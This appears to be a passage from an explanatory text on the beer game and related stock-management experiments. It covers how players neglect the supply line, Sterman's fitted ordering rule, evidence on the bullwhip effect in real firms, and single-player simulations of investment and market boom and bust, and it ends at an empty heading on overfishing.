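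In the first version she ignores the supply line (β = 0) and aims for 12 cases on the shelf, so S′ = 12. In the second she counts all of it (β = 1). She orders after each week's delivery, when two earlier orders are still on their way. Two orders of 8 make 16 cases, so her target is S′ = 12 + 16 = 28. The figures are the stock after that week's sales and the supply line just before the new order, rounded to one decimal place.

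| Week | Arrives (β = 0) | Stock (β = 0) | Order (β = 0) | Arrives (β = 1) | Stock (β = 1) | Supply line (β = 1) | Order (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 14 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 18 | 11 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 14 | 4 | 0 | 25 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 2 | 13 | 14 | 6 | 20.5 | 8.8 |
| 5 | 12 | 6 | 11 | 11 | 9 | 18.3 | 8.4 |
| 6 | 14 | 12 | 8 | 9.5 | 10.5 | 17.1 | 8.2 |
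| 7 | 13 | 17 | 5.5 | 8.8 | 11.3 | 16.6 | 8.1 |
| 8 | 11 | 20 | 4 | 8.4 | 11.6 | 16.3 | 8.0 |
| 9 | 8 | 20 | 4 | 8.2 | 11.8 | 16.1 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 17.5 | 5.3 | 8.1 | 11.9 | 16.1 | 8.0 |
| 11 | 4 | 13.5 | 7.3 | 8.0 | 12.0 | 16.0 | 8.0 |
| 12 | 4 | 9.5 | 9.3 | 8.0 | 12.0 | 16.0 | 8.0 |
| 13 | 5.3 | 6.8 | 10.6 | 8.0 | 12.0 | 16.0 | 8.0 |
| 14 | 7.3 | 6.0 | 11.0 | 8.0 | 12.0 | 16.0 | 8.0 |

In the week 2 entry, for example, β = 0 gives an order of 8 + 0.5 × (12 − 4) = 12. With β = 1, the order is 8 + 0.5 × (28 − 4 − 18) = 11.

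The stock falls to zero in week 3 in both versions, because the extra cases the shopkeeper orders can't arrive before week 4. To get back to 12 cases, she has to order 12 more than her customers buy. With β = 0 she has done so by the end of week 3, after ordering 2, 4 and 6 cases more than demand. But in week 4 she sees only 2 cases on the shelf, so she orders 5 more than she sells, and in week 5 she orders 3 more than she sells. Those 8 unnecessary cases take her stock to 20 in weeks 8 and 9. She then orders too little for several weeks, and by week 14 the stock is down to 6 and she is ordering heavily again.

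With β = 1 she orders more in week 1 than she does in the other case, but in week 2 she takes that order into account and cuts back. Her extra orders halve each week (6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 and so on) and add up to 12. The stock climbs back towards 12 without passing it.

Ignoring the supply line does more harm when a person reacts strongly. The best policy is for the shopkeeper to raise α to 1 and count the supply line. She then orders 20 cases in week 1 and 8 every week after that, and her stock is back at 12 in week 4. If she raises α to 1 but ignores the supply line, her stock swings more and more widely. It peaks at 32 in weeks 7 and 8, falls to a backlog of 4 in week 13, and peaks again at 40 in weeks 17 and 18.

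She knew from the first week that customers would buy 8 cases, so her forecast was perfect throughout, but with β = 0 she still ended up with far too much beer and then too little.

### What the benchmark measures

The $204 benchmark comes from the same rule. The best possible play is impractical to calculate because the game has so many stocks and delays that each week's position depends nonlinearly on 19 earlier quantities. Sterman therefore simulated the game over a range of plausible parameter values and took the combination with the lowest total cost. To shorten the search, he assumed that all four players used the same values, except for a lower S′ for the factory.

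The winning values were θ = 0, α = 1, β = 1 and S′ = 28, or 20 for the factory. They amount to something very simple. With θ = 0 the forecast stays at the original 4 cases, so for everyone except the factory the rule becomes:

order = 32 − (stock + supply line)

The retailer, wholesaler and distributor each keep the total of beer on the shelf and on the way at 32 cases, and the factory, with its lower S′, keeps its total at 24. After a possible top-up at the start, each player maintains that total by ordering the same amount its customer ordered, so a rise in orders from 4 to 8 cases travels up the chain unchanged.

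Specialists in inventory management call this a base-stock policy. According to *A Deep Q-Network for the Beer Game* (2017), this policy is best for every player under the game's standard costs. A different rule, or different settings for each player, might bring the cost below $204, because Sterman tried one family of rules with almost identical settings for everyone. He therefore calls the figure an upper bound on the minimum. Thompson and Badizadegan (2015), in *Valuing Information In Complex Systems*, set out to show that players who understand the system and use the available information well can expect significantly lower costs than earlier studies had found.

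In another respect the benchmark is too demanding. The computer played under the same limits on information as the players, but Sterman chose its settings by testing them on this particular game, in which demand doubles once, and they seem tailored to it. Suppose three earlier orders of 8 are on their way when the retailer decides. A total of 32 cases then covers those 24 and the new order of 8, leaving no stock on the shelf. Holding no stock costs least when demand is constant, but a first-time player could not know that demand would be constant.

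A ratio of ten to one therefore overstates how much a sensible newcomer could have saved. This overstatement is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though, because a player can order roughly what the customer orders without any special foresight, and the average wholesaler spent nearly 13 times the benchmark.

### How players ordered

Sterman estimated the four parameters separately for each of the 44 players by finding the values that best reproduced their orders.

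| Parameter | What it measures | Average player | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ | How fast the forecast follows incoming orders | 0.36 | 0 |
| α | Share of the gap ordered each week | 0.26 | 1 |
| β | Share of the supply line taken into account | 0.34 | 1 |
| S′ | Total aimed for (cases) | 17 | 28 (factory 20) |

The main result is that β averaged 0.34, meaning that people acted as though about two-thirds of the beer they had on order did not exist. Only five players took more than two-thirds of their supply line into account, and for nine players the best estimate of β was exactly zero. Four others hardly responded to their stock, so β has no meaning for them.

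On average, the rule accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in a player's orders, and it accounted for less than half for only six players. Sterman later printed five sets of orders side by side, four from real teams and one from a simulation that used the average parameters and some random noise, and asked readers to pick out the simulation. Many players dislike hearing that three pieces of information explain most of what they did, because they remember considering many more.

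The rule predicted each player's costs less well. When Sterman simulated the games with the estimated parameters, the simulated costs were about right on average but explained only 40 per cent of the differences between players. This is probably partly because small errors in one player's predicted orders change what everyone else in the chain faces.

The simulated players also did about 5 per cent better than the people they imitated. They used the same flawed parameters but applied them consistently, whereas people varied their orders from week to week for no apparent reason. Inconsistency therefore hurt the teams' results, but far less than the flaws in the rule did.

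Players also seem to have made two smaller mistakes. They seem to have based their desired stock on the stock they started with. Sterman estimates that S* averaged 13.9 cases, which is not significantly different from the 12 that everyone began with, although nothing in the rules made 12 a good target. They also seem to have wanted too little beer on order. He estimates SL* at 8.4 cases, but even at the old demand of 4 a week, a four-week delay requires 16 and a three-week delay requires 12. This second estimate is shaky because it comes from comparing S′ and β across 40 players whose targets varied widely, and it narrowly misses the usual standard of significance.

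### Two factories

The factories of two teams, Grizzly and Suds, show the effect of β in practice. The Grizzly factory had α = 0.65 and β = 0. Around week 15 its distributor began ordering much more, and the factory's stock turned into a backlog. The manager ordered about two-thirds of the gap. Nothing could arrive for three weeks, so the manager saw no improvement and ordered two-thirds again in each of the next two weeks. The three orders came to nearly twice the original gap.

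The distributor's orders had risen from 4 cases to 20. The factory's rose from 4 to 50, an increase almost three times as large, and stayed at 50 in weeks 18 and 19, when the backlog was largest. When all this beer arrived, the factory's stock reached 69 cases, while the distributor, who also had too much beer, was ordering about 5 a week. The manager still had surplus beer when the game ended and, Sterman notes, was considerably frustrated.

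The Suds factory faced more difficult demand, with its distributor's orders climbing to 50 cases in week 20. The factory's manager had α = 0.35 and β = 1.05, which means the manager took essentially the whole supply line into account. The factory's orders peaked and began to fall before its backlog reached its maximum, because the manager could tell that enough beer was already on the way. Its orders rose by 85 per cent as much as the distributor's, whereas the Grizzly factory's had risen by nearly three times as much as its own distributor's.

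A manager can absorb a surge in this way only if the surge is temporary, as the Suds distributor's was. The comparison is also limited because Sterman chose these two as illustrations and they differed in α as well as β. But the weekly example has the same result when only β and the matching target change.

### Why players neglected the supply line

Players wrote down every order they placed, so they could have worked out their supply line, the orders still outstanding, by subtracting what had arrived. Sterman reports that in many later experiments of this kind, participants ignored the supply line even when it was prominently displayed.

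Sterman suggests that players pay more attention to stock than to beer on order. Stock sits in front of them and determines this week's costs, while beer on order costs nothing until it arrives. He also thinks people have to learn to allow for delay. When his son was two, the boy would keep asking for juice while watching his father pour it. He got only one cup however often he asked, because his father kept track of the order for him.

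Players may also have had more sensible reasons for ordering too much. A player whose supplier had run out could not tell when an order would arrive, so they might have given it less weight when placing the next one. But the supplier still owed the beer and would eventually send it, so ordering the same cases again only postponed the problem and made it larger. Players might also have ordered extra because they were unsure what customers would demand. This can't be the whole explanation, since Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, found that the effect persists when all players know the distribution of customer demand.

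*How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) cites research in which AI agents built on large language models placed the orders and also failed to count the supply line fully, so human impatience may not be necessary for this error.

### Blaming the customer

After each game, Sterman asked the players to sketch what they thought customers had ordered. Only the retailers had seen those orders. Most of the other players drew a wave that rose from 4 cases a week to a peak between 12 and 40, then fell to between 0 and 12. Very few drew anything close to the actual pattern, a single increase from 4 to 8 cases a week.

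Many players said they had felt helpless. They believed customers had demanded more beer, then stopped buying just as the beer they had ordered to meet that demand began to arrive. When Sterman revealed the customers' real orders, many were shocked and some refused to believe him. Few suggested that their own decisions had caused the trouble, and fewer still mentioned delays or feedback.

Sterman describes these reactions without counting them, so their exact frequency is unknown. But the sketches varied with a player's place in the chain. Players in the factory and distributor roles, who had received the most erratic orders, drew the largest waves, and wholesalers drew smaller ones. Players seem to have assumed that the public behaved like their own immediate customer.

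They weren't wrong about that customer. The average distributor's orders did climb to 27 cases and later collapse, and the factory manager saw it happen. The mistake was to treat those orders as something that came from outside. Part of the swing was the factory's own doing:

1. The factory runs short and sends the distributor less beer than she ordered.
2. The distributor's stock falls and becomes a backlog.
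3. She gives too little weight to the beer the factory already owes her, and orders more.
4. The factory manager sees demand jump and raises production, which takes weeks to have an effect.
5. The beer arrives, the distributor has too much, and she almost stops ordering.

From the factory's position, steps 3 and 5 look like erratic customer demand. Blaming the customer is an open-loop explanation, like blaming the business cycle for the swings in employment at General Electric.

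#### How the explanation gets in the way of learning

When Sterman asked players how they could do better, many said they needed better forecasts of customer demand, as one would expect from people who believed demand had fluctuated. But forecasting was the wrong thing to improve. The shopkeeper in the weekly example had a perfect forecast and still overshot, because her β was too low. Players who blame customers have no reason to examine how they count their own orders.

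Retailers in the game saw every customer order, and from week 5 each order was for 8. They had no guarantee that this would continue, but they had far better information than anyone else in the game. Their own orders still peaked at 15 on average, and they spent about eight times the benchmark.

Experience may even strengthen the mistaken belief. A factory manager who plays again will probably see another wave of orders and take it as further proof that customers are unpredictable. Sterman concluded that seeing the results of their decisions may not be enough for people to improve if they attribute those results to other causes.

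He contrasts this with learning to use a shower or to drink in moderation, where the scalding water or the hangover comes soon and people know they caused it. The French economist Albert Aftalion made a similar comparison in the early twentieth century. A person who keeps adding coal because the room is still cold will soon overheat it, but will learn from the mistake. Aftalion thought that entrepreneurs who invest because profits are high today don't learn in the same way, and so collectively overproduce.

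Sterman did not test this account of learning. He analysed single games and did not check whether the players who drew the most accurate sketches later played better. Other researchers have since measured how much people improve with repeated play.

Teachers try to correct the open-loop explanation in the discussion after the game. In the standard guide, as Martinez-Moyano describes it, they compare the teams' graphs, point out how alike they are, and explain that people tend to look for the source of a problem outside themselves. The usual summary is that "structure produces behavior". Peter Senge, a management writer who helped develop these discussions, worries that players may take this to mean that nothing was their fault. They would then blame the system instead of the customer, and be no more likely to change how they order. The Suds manager had the same board, costs and delays as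 the Grizzly manager, but still steadied the supply chain by keeping count of the beer on order.

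## Beer game variants and evidence from real supply chains

People can also have sensible reasons for ordering more than they need, both in the beer game and in real firms:

- Demand is uncertain. When sales jump and look likely to stay high, a shop has to order more than it sells for a while, as in the earlier examples.
- Goods may run short. Suppose a supplier has 100 cases and divides them in proportion to orders between two shops that each need 60. If both order 60, each gets 50. A shop that orders 120 instead gets 67 and leaves the other with 33.
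- Each order has a fixed cost. A shop that sells 4 cases every week may order 16 every fourth week to fill a lorry. Its orders swing between 16 and zero while its sales stay the same.
- Prices change. A shop that stocks up during a discount orders little afterwards.
- Other people in the chain may make mistakes, so it can be prudent to hold some extra stock.

Croson and Donohue take the first four from a 1997 analysis by Hau Lee and colleagues. Sterman's rules already excluded three of them. Nobody competed for scarce beer, because each supplier had one customer and the factory could brew any amount. Orders had no fixed cost, and prices never changed. That left uncertain demand and distrust of the other players.

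### When players know the odds

Croson and Donohue removed most of the uncertainty about demand. They had 44 business undergraduates at the University of Minnesota play in 11 teams, on computers that did the bookkeeping. Customers bought a random number of cases each week, from 0 to 8, each equally likely. The researchers explained this to all the players and left it written on the board. The game lasted 48 weeks, and each player earned $5 plus up to $20 depending on the team's costs.

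Under these rules, high demand one week doesn't predict high demand the next, so nobody has a reason to revise a forecast. The best policy is again to keep stock plus supply line constant, so orders should be equally variable at every stage.

The top row of the table shows what happened instead. The figures are variances (the average squared distance from the mean). The customer variance comes from the list of weekly demands in Katok and Hyndman (2023), *Replication Report for "Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect"*.

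| Variance of orders | Customers | Retailer | Wholesaler | Distributor | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players see only their own stock | 6.8 | 10.7 | 18.6 | 47.8 | 58.0 |
| Players see everyone's stock | 6.8 | 10.1 | 17.0 | 23.2 | 36.4 |

When players saw only their own stock, orders became more variable at 27 of the 33 links between players (82 per cent). Croson and Donohue estimated how each player's orders responded to stock and to the supply line. On average, an extra case in stock reduced the next order by 0.24 of a case, and an extra case on order reduced it by 0.03. Under the best policy, either would reduce it by a whole case. All 44 players gave the supply line less weight than their stock. The ratio of the two averages is about 0.13, compared with an average β of 0.34 in Sterman's 1989 results. Knowing the distribution of demand therefore did not lead players to account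 for what they had already ordered.

Croson and Donohue also ran the game at a meeting of logistics professionals. They excluded one team because two of its members had colluded, which left 16 people. Fifteen of them underweighted the supply line. Orders became more variable at 9 of 12 links, which would happen by chance about 7 per cent of the time. The players were unpaid volunteers and many already knew the game, so they may not be typical of their profession, although knowing the game should, if anything, have helped them.

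### Showing everyone's stock

Another 44 students played the game with an on-screen bar chart showing the stock or backlog of all four team members. With the chart, the variance of distributors' orders was about half as large, and that of factories' orders was 37 per cent lower. The variance for retailers and wholesalers fell by less than a tenth.

Players who had the chart still neglected the supply line. An extra case on order reduced their next order by only 0.03 of a case, and 42 of the 44 players gave the supply line too little weight. Croson and Donohue think the chart instead helped distributors and factories see when the players below them were running low, so they could prepare for a large order.

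The evidence for this benefit is fairly weak. Across all players, the reduction in variance just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056 on a two-sided test). Katok and Hyndman oversaw a replication with 260 students at the University of Texas at Dallas and 224 at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. At Dallas, the median variance was 17.6 with the chart and 20.5 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At Madison, it was 19.8 with the chart and 30.9 without it, which was just significant. These tests probably overstate the evidence because they treat every player as a separate observation, although teammates react to one another's orders. Still, variance was lower with the chart in all three samples. The replication did not retest the neglect of the supply line.

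### When demand never changes

Players who know the odds still don't know next week's demand, and may want spare beer as insurance. In *Order Stability in Supply Chains* (2014), Croson, Donohue and colleagues, including Sterman, removed this reason as well. Students played a version of the game in which customers bought exactly 4 cases every week. The researchers announced this publicly, displayed it on every screen, and used a quiz to check that everyone had understood.

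Each player began with no stock and 4 cases due to arrive every week. A team would have had no costs if all four players had ordered 4 cases every week, but none of the ten teams came close to that result. Even after the researchers excluded the two most extreme teams, the factories' highest weekly order averaged 215 cases, compared with 32 in Sterman's original game. In one excluded team, a wholesaler ordered 30,000 cases in a single week.

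#### Coordination risk

Croson and colleagues suggest that players were partly responding to what they call coordination risk, the danger that teammates will order badly because they don't know the best rule or don't follow it. A player who fears this may sensibly want extra stock.

Suppose a wholesaler with no stock receives an order for 8 cases instead of the usual 4. She immediately orders 4 extra, but they take four weeks to arrive. Until then she owes the retailer 4 cases, which costs her $1 per case per week, or $16 in total. Four spare cases would have prevented this, but together they cost $2 for every week they sit on the shelf. The $16 would cover eight weeks of storage, and the shelf is empty for the four weeks it takes to replace the cases, so the spare cases are worth having if such surprises happen more than once every twelve weeks.

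But she can build up spare stock only by ordering more than 4, and her distributor has no stock either. Her larger order gives him the kind of surprise she was worried about. If he then neglects his own supply line, he orders too much and gives the factory a larger surprise.

After the game, several players wrote that they had known 4 was the best order but did not expect their teammates to stick to it. One retailer had tried to keep 4 cases in stock "just in case something happened along the line".

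The researchers tested this explanation with three more versions of the game, each with 40 new students. In one, they publicly announced the best rule, which is to keep stock plus outstanding orders at 16 cases, or 12 for the factory. In another, they announced the rule and gave each student three computer partners that followed it. In the last, they did not announce the rule but started every player with 12 cases in stock. The table omits the outliers that the researchers excluded. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures how much a player's orders varied.

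| Version | Standard deviation of orders (median) | α (median) | β (median) | Team cost (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant demand only | 15.7 | 0.47 | 0.08 | $9,151 |
| Best rule announced | 5.4 | 0.28 | 0.10 | $3,396 |
| Rule announced, computer partners | 1.7 | 0.24 | 0.14 | $47 |
| 12 cases in stock at the start | 3.8 | 0.26 | 0.24 | $1,890 |

Orders were much steadier in all three new versions. Part of the improvement with computer partners was automatic, because most of those students received steady orders. The retailers in the constant-demand version are a fairer comparison, because they also received an order for 4 every week. The median standard deviation of their orders was 3.9, still more than twice that of the students with computer partners.

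Distrust therefore seems to make the swings worse, but it doesn't fully explain why they start. In the constant-demand version, 72 per cent of players ordered something other than 4 before anything unusual had happened to them. When their partners were computers, so that they had nobody to distrust, 69 per cent still did. Some may not have believed the instructions, or may have been bored by the prospect of ordering 4 every week.

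Players also did not count much more of their supply line, even though the announced rule told them to include outstanding orders. The median player still ignored about nine-tenths of those orders. These players did not use the right rule when they were given it, much like the participants who could pick out the principle of mass balance but not the graph that showed it.

The share of the gap that players tried to close with each order, α, did fall, although the differences were at best marginally significant. As in the single-shop example, a milder reaction makes neglect of the supply line less harmful. Croson and colleagues compare this to driving. A driver following closely has to brake hard whenever the car ahead slows, while one who has left more distance can ease off the accelerator.

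#### What this means for the original game

Some of the over-ordering in Sterman's game was probably reasonable caution, so misperception probably doesn't explain all the excess cost. But his players had less reason for caution than those in the constant-demand version. They started with 12 cases each, the same buffer that later made orders steadier, and they could see one another's stock on the board.

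Caution also can't justify ignoring the supply line. A player who distrusts her teammates has a reason to aim for more beer (a higher S′ in Sterman's ordering rule), but not to count less of the beer on its way (a lower β). If she wants 10 spare cases, she can add 10 to her target and still subtract everything she has on order.

The estimates from the constant-demand version fit this distinction. The median S′ was 4.4 cases, while the correct total was 16 for everyone except the factory. A player who wanted three or four spare cases and forgot nearly all the beer on order would have a target of about that size.

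About a fifth of the players in these experiments also seem to have hoarded, raising their targets when large orders came in or deliveries slowed. Nobody in the game was competing for scarce goods, so hoarding only added to the backlog.

### Shorter delays and shared sales data

In an earlier survey, *Experimental Economics and Supply-Chain Management* (2002), Croson and Donohue suggested two other remedies: shortening the delays and showing everyone what customers were buying. Steckel, Gupta and Banerji tested both in *Supply Chain Decision Making* (2004), using a simulation based on the beer game. Shorter delays helped, but shared sales data helped only with some patterns of demand.

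The single-shop example shows why shorter delays should help. The shopkeeper who ignored her supply line aimed for 12 cases but reached 20 when deliveries took three weeks. If deliveries took two weeks, her stock would peak at 14. If they took one week, it would not overshoot, because each order would arrive before she placed the next and she would have no outstanding orders to overlook.

Showing sales data to players who wrongly blame customers for the swings does not always help. Steckel and colleagues found that it could do harm when demand kept changing, as it does when sales rise in an S-shaped curve. They suggest that the data distracted players further up the chain from their own supply line and the orders from their own customer, which were more immediately useful.

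### The bullwhip effect in real firms

Researchers look for the bullwhip effect in real supply chains by comparing the variability of a firm's or industry's purchases or production with that of its sales. Case studies have found amplification in the supply chains for pasta, soup, frozen dinners and toys. However, Bray and Mendelson (2012) warn in *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect* that such studies may be a biased sample, since a case study of the effect will naturally feature a company that has it.

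Cachon, Randall and Schmidt (2007), in *In Search of the Bullwhip Effect*, studied whole US industries. Wholesale industries amplified the variability of demand, but retail industries generally did not, nor did most manufacturing industries. Seasonality explains much of this. A toy factory that knows Christmas is coming can build up stock over the summer, so its production varies less than its sales. Bray and Mendelson report that 39 of the study's 75 industries showed amplification in the raw data, and 61 did after Cachon and colleagues removed the seasonal pattern.

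Bray and Mendelson studied individual firms, using the accounts of more than 4,000 listed American companies from 1974 to 2008. They found amplification in 65 per cent of them. The variance of a firm's orders exceeded that of its demand by 15.8 per cent on average, but by only 6.7 per cent for the median firm. The average was about 20 per cent for manufacturers and 18 per cent for wholesalers, while retailers showed no amplification on average.

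The two studies differ partly because amplification disappears when researchers add firms together. If one firm over-orders in spring and another in autumn, their combined orders may look steady. Seasonal smoothing doesn't cancel out this way because many firms do it at the same time. When Bray and Mendelson grouped their firms into progressively broader industries, average amplification fell from 15.8 per cent to 5.5, then 1.2, then slightly below zero.

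Amplification was much milder in these firms than among Croson and Donohue's students, where the variance of wholesalers' orders was 73 per cent higher than that of retailers' orders. But the company accounts are quarterly, and a firm that orders far too much one month and far too little the next can look steady in them. The game's weekly order records show such swings.

#### Amplification without error

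A firm that makes no mistakes may still amplify swings in demand. Bray and Mendelson show this with a mathematical model of a firm that pays for having the wrong amount of both stock and production capacity. The cheapest policy is to let orders vary more than sales if stock errors are relatively expensive and surprises in demand over the next few weeks or months tend to go in the same direction. If capacity errors are relatively expensive, it is cheaper to keep production steady.

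Managers also amplified some demand changes that they knew about well in advance. Excluding seasonal patterns, Bray and Mendelson attribute about half of the amplification to changes that firms learned of less than three months ahead, and 30 per cent to changes they could foresee more than nine months ahead. Panicked week-to-week ordering, as in the beer game, therefore explains only part of what happens in firms.

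Competition for scarce goods is another cause of the bullwhip effect. Bray, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect*, analysed 1,370 days of transactions between one supplier and 73 stores. When the supplier ran low, the stores rushed to stock up before the goods ran out. These runs raised measures of the bullwhip effect by 6 to 19 per cent, so most of the amplification in this chain had other causes.

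Data on orders and sales alone aren't enough to estimate how much of the remaining amplification comes from misperception. A firm that orders by the lorryload can have the same figures as one that forgets its outstanding orders. Steady orders don't prove good judgement either, since a firm that smooths its production for the season may still neglect its supply line.

To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need to know what stock a manager had when placing each order, what was already on its way, and what demand the manager expected. The beer game provides most of this information, so the evidence that experienced people neglect the supply line still comes mainly from executives and logistics professionals playing it.

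## Single-player simulations of investment, markets and natural resources

In the beer game, distrust of teammates gives players one good reason to order too much. That reason disappears in simulations where a single person makes every decision. Sterman's *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making*, published in 1989, the same year as his beer game study, reported a single-player experiment on capital investment.

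Each of the 49 players ran the industry that makes capital, meaning the machines and buildings that firms need for production. The industry has two customers, the consumer goods sector and itself, since it needs machines to make machines. Each turn, the player decides only how much new capital to order for the industry's own use. The game lasts 36 turns, each representing two years.

At the start the industry can produce 500 units a turn. A tenth of its capital wears out every turn, so the player must order 50 units to replace it. The consumer goods sector orders 450, which brings total demand to 500 and matches capacity exactly. In the third turn, consumer goods orders rise to 500 without warning and stay there. Capacity, K, now has to cover those orders plus the industry's own replacements:

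K = 500 + 0.1 × K, so K ≈ 556

The screen displayed every quantity in the system. Players had no time limit and could look at a graph of the whole game before each decision. The only thing they didn't know was what the consumer goods sector would order next. The players were MIT students of management and engineering, scientists and economists from several countries, and executives with experience of investment decisions, including some company presidents.

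A player's score was the average gap between the industry's capacity and the amount it needed to produce, so lower was better. The figures in brackets exclude one player's game, which scored 8,229.

| | Average player | Best possible |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 591 (432) | 19 |
| First peak in capacity | 2,232 (1,703) | 630 |
| Largest order in one turn | 629 (518) | 260 |
| Length of a cycle | 46 years (45) | no cycle |

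Only four players had steadied the industry by the end, and the lowest score, 78, was about four times the optimum. In a typical game, the player ordered 150 units in year 4 and, as shortages grew, 500 in year 10. By year 12 the backlog was so large that the industry needed to produce 1,590 units. Then capacity caught up, the backlog cleared and demand collapsed. Earlier orders kept arriving until capacity passed 1,600 units. The player stopped ordering and capacity shrank for 24 years, until it fell too far and a second cycle began.

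### Orders that create their own demand

An order for capital adds to demand at once but to capacity only later. Suppose the industry can make 500 units, the consumer goods sector wants 500, and the player orders 50 to replace worn-out machines. Demand exceeds capacity by 50 units, which go into the backlog. If the player instead orders 150 units to close the gap faster, the shortage that turn is 150. The industry can then fill only 77 per cent of the orders it receives, including those for its own machines, so some of the new machines arrive late.

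Many players were confused when ordering more capital seemed to make the shortage worse, and surprised when demand dropped just as they caught up with it. Much of that demand had been their own orders and the backlog those orders had caused.

Sterman fitted a rule to the players' decisions. It was much like the one he used for the beer game, except that it starts from the amount needed to replace worn-out capital instead of expected demand. The rule accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in orders. In 27 of the 49 games, the estimated response to the supply line was zero or too small to distinguish from zero. For about a fifth of players, the fitted rule produced chaos in simulation, meaning swings that never settle into a repeating pattern even though nothing in the system is random.

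Sterman then simulated the rule with the players' average settings, once in the full game and once with the industry's orders removed from the demand it faced. In the full game, the rule produced large cycles like the players'. With the feedback removed, capacity reached its new level quickly, without oscillating. The same rule would serve the manager of a small firm quite well, because one small firm's orders hardly affect the demand for its product. The players seem to have used a sensible rule in a system where its main assumption, that orders don't affect demand, was false.

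The second cycle had a similar cause. One player waited from year 20 to year 56 for surplus capacity to wear out. When capacity had fallen to 570, the player ordered 60 units to replace the next round of losses. The order raised demand from 500 to 560 just as capacity fell to 510, and the shortages returned. It had seemed well timed because the player was aiming for the demand shown on the screen, which was low only because the industry had stopped ordering from itself.

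### Varying the feedback and the delay

All of Sterman's players faced the same feedback, so their results can't show how much of their difficulty it caused. *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks* (Diehl, 1989) varied the strength of the feedback. Players adjusted production for 30 turns to keep an inventory near zero while sales changed unpredictably. They incurred costs whenever inventory departed from zero and whenever they changed production.

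Part of the sales depended on the player's own production. When the strength of this effect was +0.6, producing 10 more units caused 6 more sales, so the net flow into the inventory rose by only 4. At −0.6, the same increase reduced sales by 6, so the net flow rose by 16. Depending on the condition, sales responded immediately, after two turns or after four. These settings gave 13 conditions, counting zero strength only once because delay made no difference there, and Diehl told players which one they faced. The table shows the lowest possible cost divided by the actual cost, so 1 is a perfect score.

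| Delay before sales respond | −0.6 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 2 turns | 0.45 | 0.67 | – | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| 4 turns | 0.44 | 0.55 | – | 0.66 | 0.49 |

People did best without feedback and worst when it was strong in either direction. Averaged over the delays, scores fell from 0.70 with no feedback to about 0.48 with feedback of −0.6 and 0.49 with +0.6. The evidence is thin, because only nine people finished all 13 games and the effect of positive feedback was not statistically significant.

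The length of the delay made no visible difference, with average scores of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.53 for the three delays. This does not necessarily conflict with the beer game experiments, in which shorter delays helped. Diehl's players changed their inventory immediately and only the side effect on sales came late, so they had no supply line to keep track of.

In *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making*, Diehl and Sterman (1995) revisited the question with another stock management game and again found that the strength of the feedback affected how well people did.

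### Boom and bust in a new market

Diehl's task was abstract, and most of Sterman's players had never run anything like a whole industry. *Boom, bust, and failures to learn in experimental markets* (Paich and Sterman, 1992) used a problem closer to its participants' training. In the experiment, 122 students, mostly management students at MIT, each launched a new product and ran the firm for ten simulated years. Every quarter, they set a price and a target for production capacity, which took about a year to reach. Their only competitor was a simulated firm that followed simple rules.

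The market grows because customers tell other people about the product. But the people who have not yet bought it are a stock that shrinks with every first purchase. Once most of them have bought, sales fall to the level of replacements. The faster the product spreads, the sooner and more steeply sales fall. Sales at the video game company Atari roughly doubled every year, from $35 million in 1976 to more than $2 billion, but the company lost $539 million in 1983 as the market filled up.

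One student faced a market with strong word of mouth and few repeat purchases. The student wrote in a log of planning to build capacity for 500,000 units a quarter "and vow never to add", then made the same vow at 1 million and again at 1.5 million. The student eventually raised the target to 5 million. Orders peaked at about 2.7 million in quarter 12, but capacity kept growing until quarter 18. By quarter 21 the firm had lost $475 million. The student wrote "This was humiliating" in the last entry, though their profits over all five games were above average.

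#### The simple rule

Paich and Sterman compared the students with a rule that knows nothing about market saturation and ignores the competitor. It sets the price at 25 per cent above unit cost, and it sets capacity by this formula:

target capacity = 0.5 × industry sales × (1 + growth rate)^2.88 × (backlog ÷ capacity)^0.83

Under this rule, the firm aims for half the market, allows for growth while new capacity is under construction, and builds more if orders are piling up. If the industry sold 1 million units last quarter, sales are growing by 10 per cent a quarter, and the firm's backlog equals its capacity, the target is about 658,000 units.

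The rule made more money than the student in 492 of 565 games (87 per cent). On average, students earned less than a quarter of its profit. Their decisions suggest why. When the market grows by 10 per cent, the rule raises its target by 32 per cent, but the average student raised theirs by less than 1 per cent. Students also responded less than half as strongly as the rule to a growing backlog. They hardly adjusted their prices to the backlog at all, and many cut prices to match the competitor when they already had more orders than they could fill.

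The rule is less naive than it looks, however, because Paich and Sterman chose its exponents, 2.88 and 0.83, by searching for the values that earned the most over these same markets. Students playing their first game had no way of knowing those values. That advantage should have shrunk as the students gained experience, yet only 17 per cent beat the rule in their fifth game.

#### Stronger feedback, worse results

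Each student played five markets, which differed in the strength of word of mouth and the share of customers who bought again. When word of mouth was weak and repeat purchases were common, students earned $605 million on average and the rule earned $922 million. When word of mouth was strong and repeat purchases were rare, students lost $121 million on average and the rule earned $229 million.

The two shortfalls are nearly the same in dollars, $317 million and $350 million, so the finding that people do worse under stronger feedback depends on comparing profits with what each market could yield. That comparison is reasonable because a market with few repeat purchases is much smaller in the long run. Paich and Sterman found the same pattern when they divided profits by sales.

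The students had ten days for the work, kept written logs and earned extra course credit for profits. The paper reports that their average profit rose from 13 per cent of the rule's in the first game to 63 per cent in the fifth, although its regression estimates are lower, at −12 and 54 per cent. But the students improved no more in the markets with strong feedback, where they had most to learn.

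The players learned roughly how large the market would be. The capacity they had in mind before a game began rose from about 300,000 units to nearly 900,000, and they paid less attention to current sales with each game. One student planned to build enough capacity early to meet the expected replacement sales, and to accept whatever share of the boom that allowed. Planning this way worked because the number of potential customers was the same in every game. A manager who applied what the players learned to a product with a different market would start with the wrong capacity target.

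### Overfishing without competitors

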